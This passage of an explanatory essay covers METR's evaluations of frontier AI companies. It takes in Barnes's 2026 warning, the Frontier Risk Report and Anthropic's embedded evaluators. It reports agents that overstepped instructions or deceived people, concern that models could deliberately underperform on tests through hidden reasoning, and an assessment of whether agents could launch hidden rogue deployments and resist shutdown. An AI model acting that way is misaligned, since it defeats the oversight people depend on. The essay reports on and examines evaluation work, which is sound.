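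Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, went further. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He accepted that progress had sped up. A narration of his essay on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) gives the horizon's doubling time as around 135 days for 2025, against about 185 before. But he had thought the year might bring something more dramatic, such as an eight-hour horizon by August. He calculated that the horizon would have to double every 96 days for models to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and he considered that pace unlikely. The Information's later figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is closer to that pace than he expected.

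Barnes and Greenblatt agreed about the graph, but she compared the pace of progress with the world's preparations, while he compared it with his own earlier expectations. Neither gives much support to Fleuret or Marcus, at least for software tasks.

Second Thoughts' *GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent* raised a better objection, arguing that the latest models were still hopeless at getting around in the real world. One of its examples was an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had made up a payment account while running a small shop, set prices without cost information, and lost track of its inability to deliver purchases by hand. METR instead used similar failures, including errors in stocking a vending machine, to argue that its tests are more likely to overstate the danger than to miss it if agents do worse in messy settings than on the tests.

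## The warning of May 2026 and METR's access to the AI companies

In May 2026 Barnes published a short statement for people who assume that the state of AI can't be that bad because experts must be dealing with it. As one of those experts, she wrote that "we are *not* on top of it". The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström reproduced the full statement in *The situation we are in* (2026).

Barnes wrote that AI companies are likely on track to build systems that could cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity, quite possibly within a few years. She said the companies are rushing and haven't mastered the basics: models regularly go against what users want, developers train them on things they meant to avoid, and security probably isn't good enough to stop an adversary from stealing a dangerous model. She added that METR, other independent groups and the companies' own safety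 teams feel "woefully under-resourced". She argued that any reasonable civilisation would be going much more slowly, because getting the benefits of AI a little sooner is worth little compared with the risk of an irreversible mistake.

Häggström wrote that she had made the statement earlier that week, but he didn't name the platform. The "IMO" and the asterisks for emphasis suggest a social media post, probably on X, but this is a guess.

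### What she had already said in 2025

Barnes had said much of this a year earlier in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. She wanted people to stop assuming that experts would tell them when it was time to panic. She argued that even someone who cares only about people alive today should refuse a 1% risk of an AI takeover to get AI's benefits sooner. She wouldn't have been surprised if AI could improve itself without human help within two years, and she thought there might be a 1% chance of it within six to nine months.

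The 2026 statement is blunter than her earlier argument, which rested on a small probability. She wrote that systems capable of causing extinction were likely on the way. She was still describing what such systems could do, not predicting that they would do it.

In the interview she also explained why she thought the companies' tests gave so little protection. Most testing took place just before a public release, which is late for the reasons METR later acknowledged with GPT-5. By then the company has also spent a lot of money on the model and finds it hard not to use it. She wanted companies to test their best existing model before they started training the next one, compare the results with the safeguards they expected to have ready, and check again partway through training. She suggested, as "a bit of a hot take", that testing before release could do harm if it delayed the release. Outside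 experts can examine a released model and raise the alarm, and the company can then withdraw it unless the model is open source. Outsiders can't examine a model that the company only uses internally.

She also worried that a model could deliberately underperform on METR's tests without anyone noticing if it reasoned at length where evaluators couldn't see, as OpenAI's o1 did. She didn't think o1 was likely to be doing this. But she had read ten published examples of its reasoning and found odd shorthand and half-sentences in some of them, and she expected more training to move the reasoning further from ordinary English.

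### Fact, forecast and values

Evidence can settle parts of the May statement. Models do go against users' wishes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes agents that routinely overstepped their instructions or deceived people when a task was hard. Evidence could also show whether developers train models on things they meant to avoid and whether their security would hold, but the companies have most of the records.

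The claim about extinction is a forecast. Time horizons show how quickly agents are improving at software tasks, not how close a system is to being able to wipe people out or whether it would try.

Her case for going slower depends partly on values and partly on how much a delay would reduce the risk. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of a takeover that kills everyone means 80 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. A one-year delay that removed the whole 1% risk would therefore save lives on balance, even if AI could have prevented all 60 million deaths. If the delay removed only a tenth of a percentage point, whether it was worthwhile would depend on how many deaths AI could prevent and how much weight one gives to future generations. Someone who expects a less careful rival to catch up during the delay may doubt that it would reduce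 the risk at all.

Häggström agreed with Barnes and thought the warning carried much more weight from her than from him because she sees so directly what is happening at the companies. That seems right about the companies' safety practices and the state of evaluation, but her access gives her less of an advantage in estimating the probability of extinction, and hardly any in judging what risks a society should accept. He also went further than she did by calling for legislation and binding international agreements. He wrote that polite requests to Amodei and Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, would not be enough while both seemed to think that coordination was impossible.

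Amodei called for a slower pace that September. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Mother Jones noted that the people whose main fear about AI is extinction are still a small group, that others hotly contest many of their premises, and that most of the group expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

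### The Frontier Risk Report

Barnes's argument that evaluators should examine companies' internal models became the basis of a METR project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI agents. METR assessed companies instead of single models, so it could repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a model release.

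METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To judge the means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including working out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research group Epoch AI, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they completed tasks that would take people weeks. Agents did much worse on tasks that needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary might do.

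METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

The results on hidden reasoning were better than Barnes had feared in 2025. Because of its design, each company's best model could not reason at length without writing the reasoning down. The companies also said they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible, which would have made it less trustworthy. METR therefore thought monitoring the agents' reasoning would probably work.

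METR's summary gives no probabilities, only words such as "plausibly". Readers cannot tell whether METR put the chance of a small rogue deployment at 5% or 50%, or what would have to change before METR would become alarmed. This makes it hard to use the report to test Barnes's much stronger warning.

The companies had no right to approve the report, an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. But each could decide which of its non-public information METR disclosed, and could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. So readers can't tell from the four names alone whether another company started and then withdrew. METR planned to run a similar assessment in late 2026.

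### Too few people

Barnes's complaint about resources is easier to check. Besides the Frontier Risk Report, METR lists eight reviews and tests of companies' models, monitoring systems and safety reports between March and early November 2026. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* puts METR's staff at about 35. It also reports that Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers, and that the problem was talent, not money. METR's job postings offered salaries of up to $503,000, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

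METR is more positive about hiring in its own progress report, where it cites "strong interest from candidates" and mentions researchers from top PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. It wrote the report for supporters, so a focus on successes is to be expected. The two accounts are still compatible, because METR can attract good people and have too few for the work that companies and governments ask it to do.

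METR, a small organisation, must also protect the secrets that companies share with it. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive.

### METR staff inside Anthropic

On 12 September Amodei proposed a much larger role for METR in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted every leading AI company to accept embedded evaluators, such as METR, who would come from outside the company but have continuing access like that of employees. These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this, and Altman supported the idea.

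METR had already tried shorter versions. One of its staff had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, and METR and Redwood Research later did a similar exercise at OpenAI.

Anthropic announced the terms on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without approval, though Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators get less favourable terms.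 The biosafety group SecureBio, for example, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

These are much better terms than METR had for GPT-4 or GPT-5. The obvious weakness is the team's small size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, but he still preferred the arrangement to having none.

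### Two years of progress in one

While Anthropic was setting up this scheme, four METR researchers were already working there on the separate question of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They worked from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its report on 5 November.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

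The finding depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic could use. The system card for Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, gave a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz thought a single jump with Claude Mythos could still explain the scores of the public models, but not once the internal models were included. This is good evidence for what Barnes told 80,000 Hours about the danger of a gap between what companies have and what outsiders can examine.

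METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, again very uncertain, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures, reporting in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company equally. For example, if half the time needed to develop a model went on work that staff could do 12 times as fast, and the other half on waiting for experiments that ran no faster, development as a whole would be only about 1.85 times as fast.

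METR also conducted about 15 interviews, which were consistent with a doubling, and saw no bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training.

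The index may also exaggerate progress on messier tasks, because it covers work that a program or a language model can grade. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. OpenAI soon published a study of its own models with richer data. According to Mother Jones, the study found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Until researchers explain the difference, it is safer to treat the doubling as a finding about Anthropic than about AI companies in general.

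Outsiders can't properly check even that finding. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post on X that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

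Mother Jones quotes Barnes's colleague Ajeya Cotra on the report, but not Barnes. Cotra said Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a comment Mowshowitz also quotes. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to that policy.

### Can METR act as a check on Anthropic?

Four days after Amodei's essay, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has a few dozen staff to Anthropic's thousands, and Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. The tokens METR accepts from AI companies are worth money, since the companies sell use of their models by the token. Gyges also traced $10 million of METR's funding, through a RAND Corporation programme, to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges argued that an accountant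 with such connections would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

METR says it uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Tokens spent on testing a company's model are a cost of the test more than a benefit to METR. The rest save METR money, so Gyges has a point about those. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one co-author of the November report during the project. The co-author declined. Under METR's new policy, such an offer would require them to step aside. No METR employee owned Anthropic shares at the time.

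In the Frontier Risk Report, METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It had been slow to challenge redactions, avoided comparing companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Disclosing this conflict of interest lets readers judge it but doesn't remove it. A reader commented below the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

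METR has also published its disagreements. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from automated research, it expected Anthropic to change the public version. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. The November finding is harder to interpret as a sign of independence. It was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, but the company was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have liked to hear that its research had doubled in speed.

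Gyges is right about METR's authority, and METR doesn't claim otherwise. It wrote that the Frontier Risk Report pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", much as Barnes had warned in 2024 that nobody should think METR had the problem covered. The comparison with bank examiners came from Amodei and Anthropic. Examiners have legal powers, whereas METR can publish its objections but cannot make Anthropic release evidence or hold back a model.
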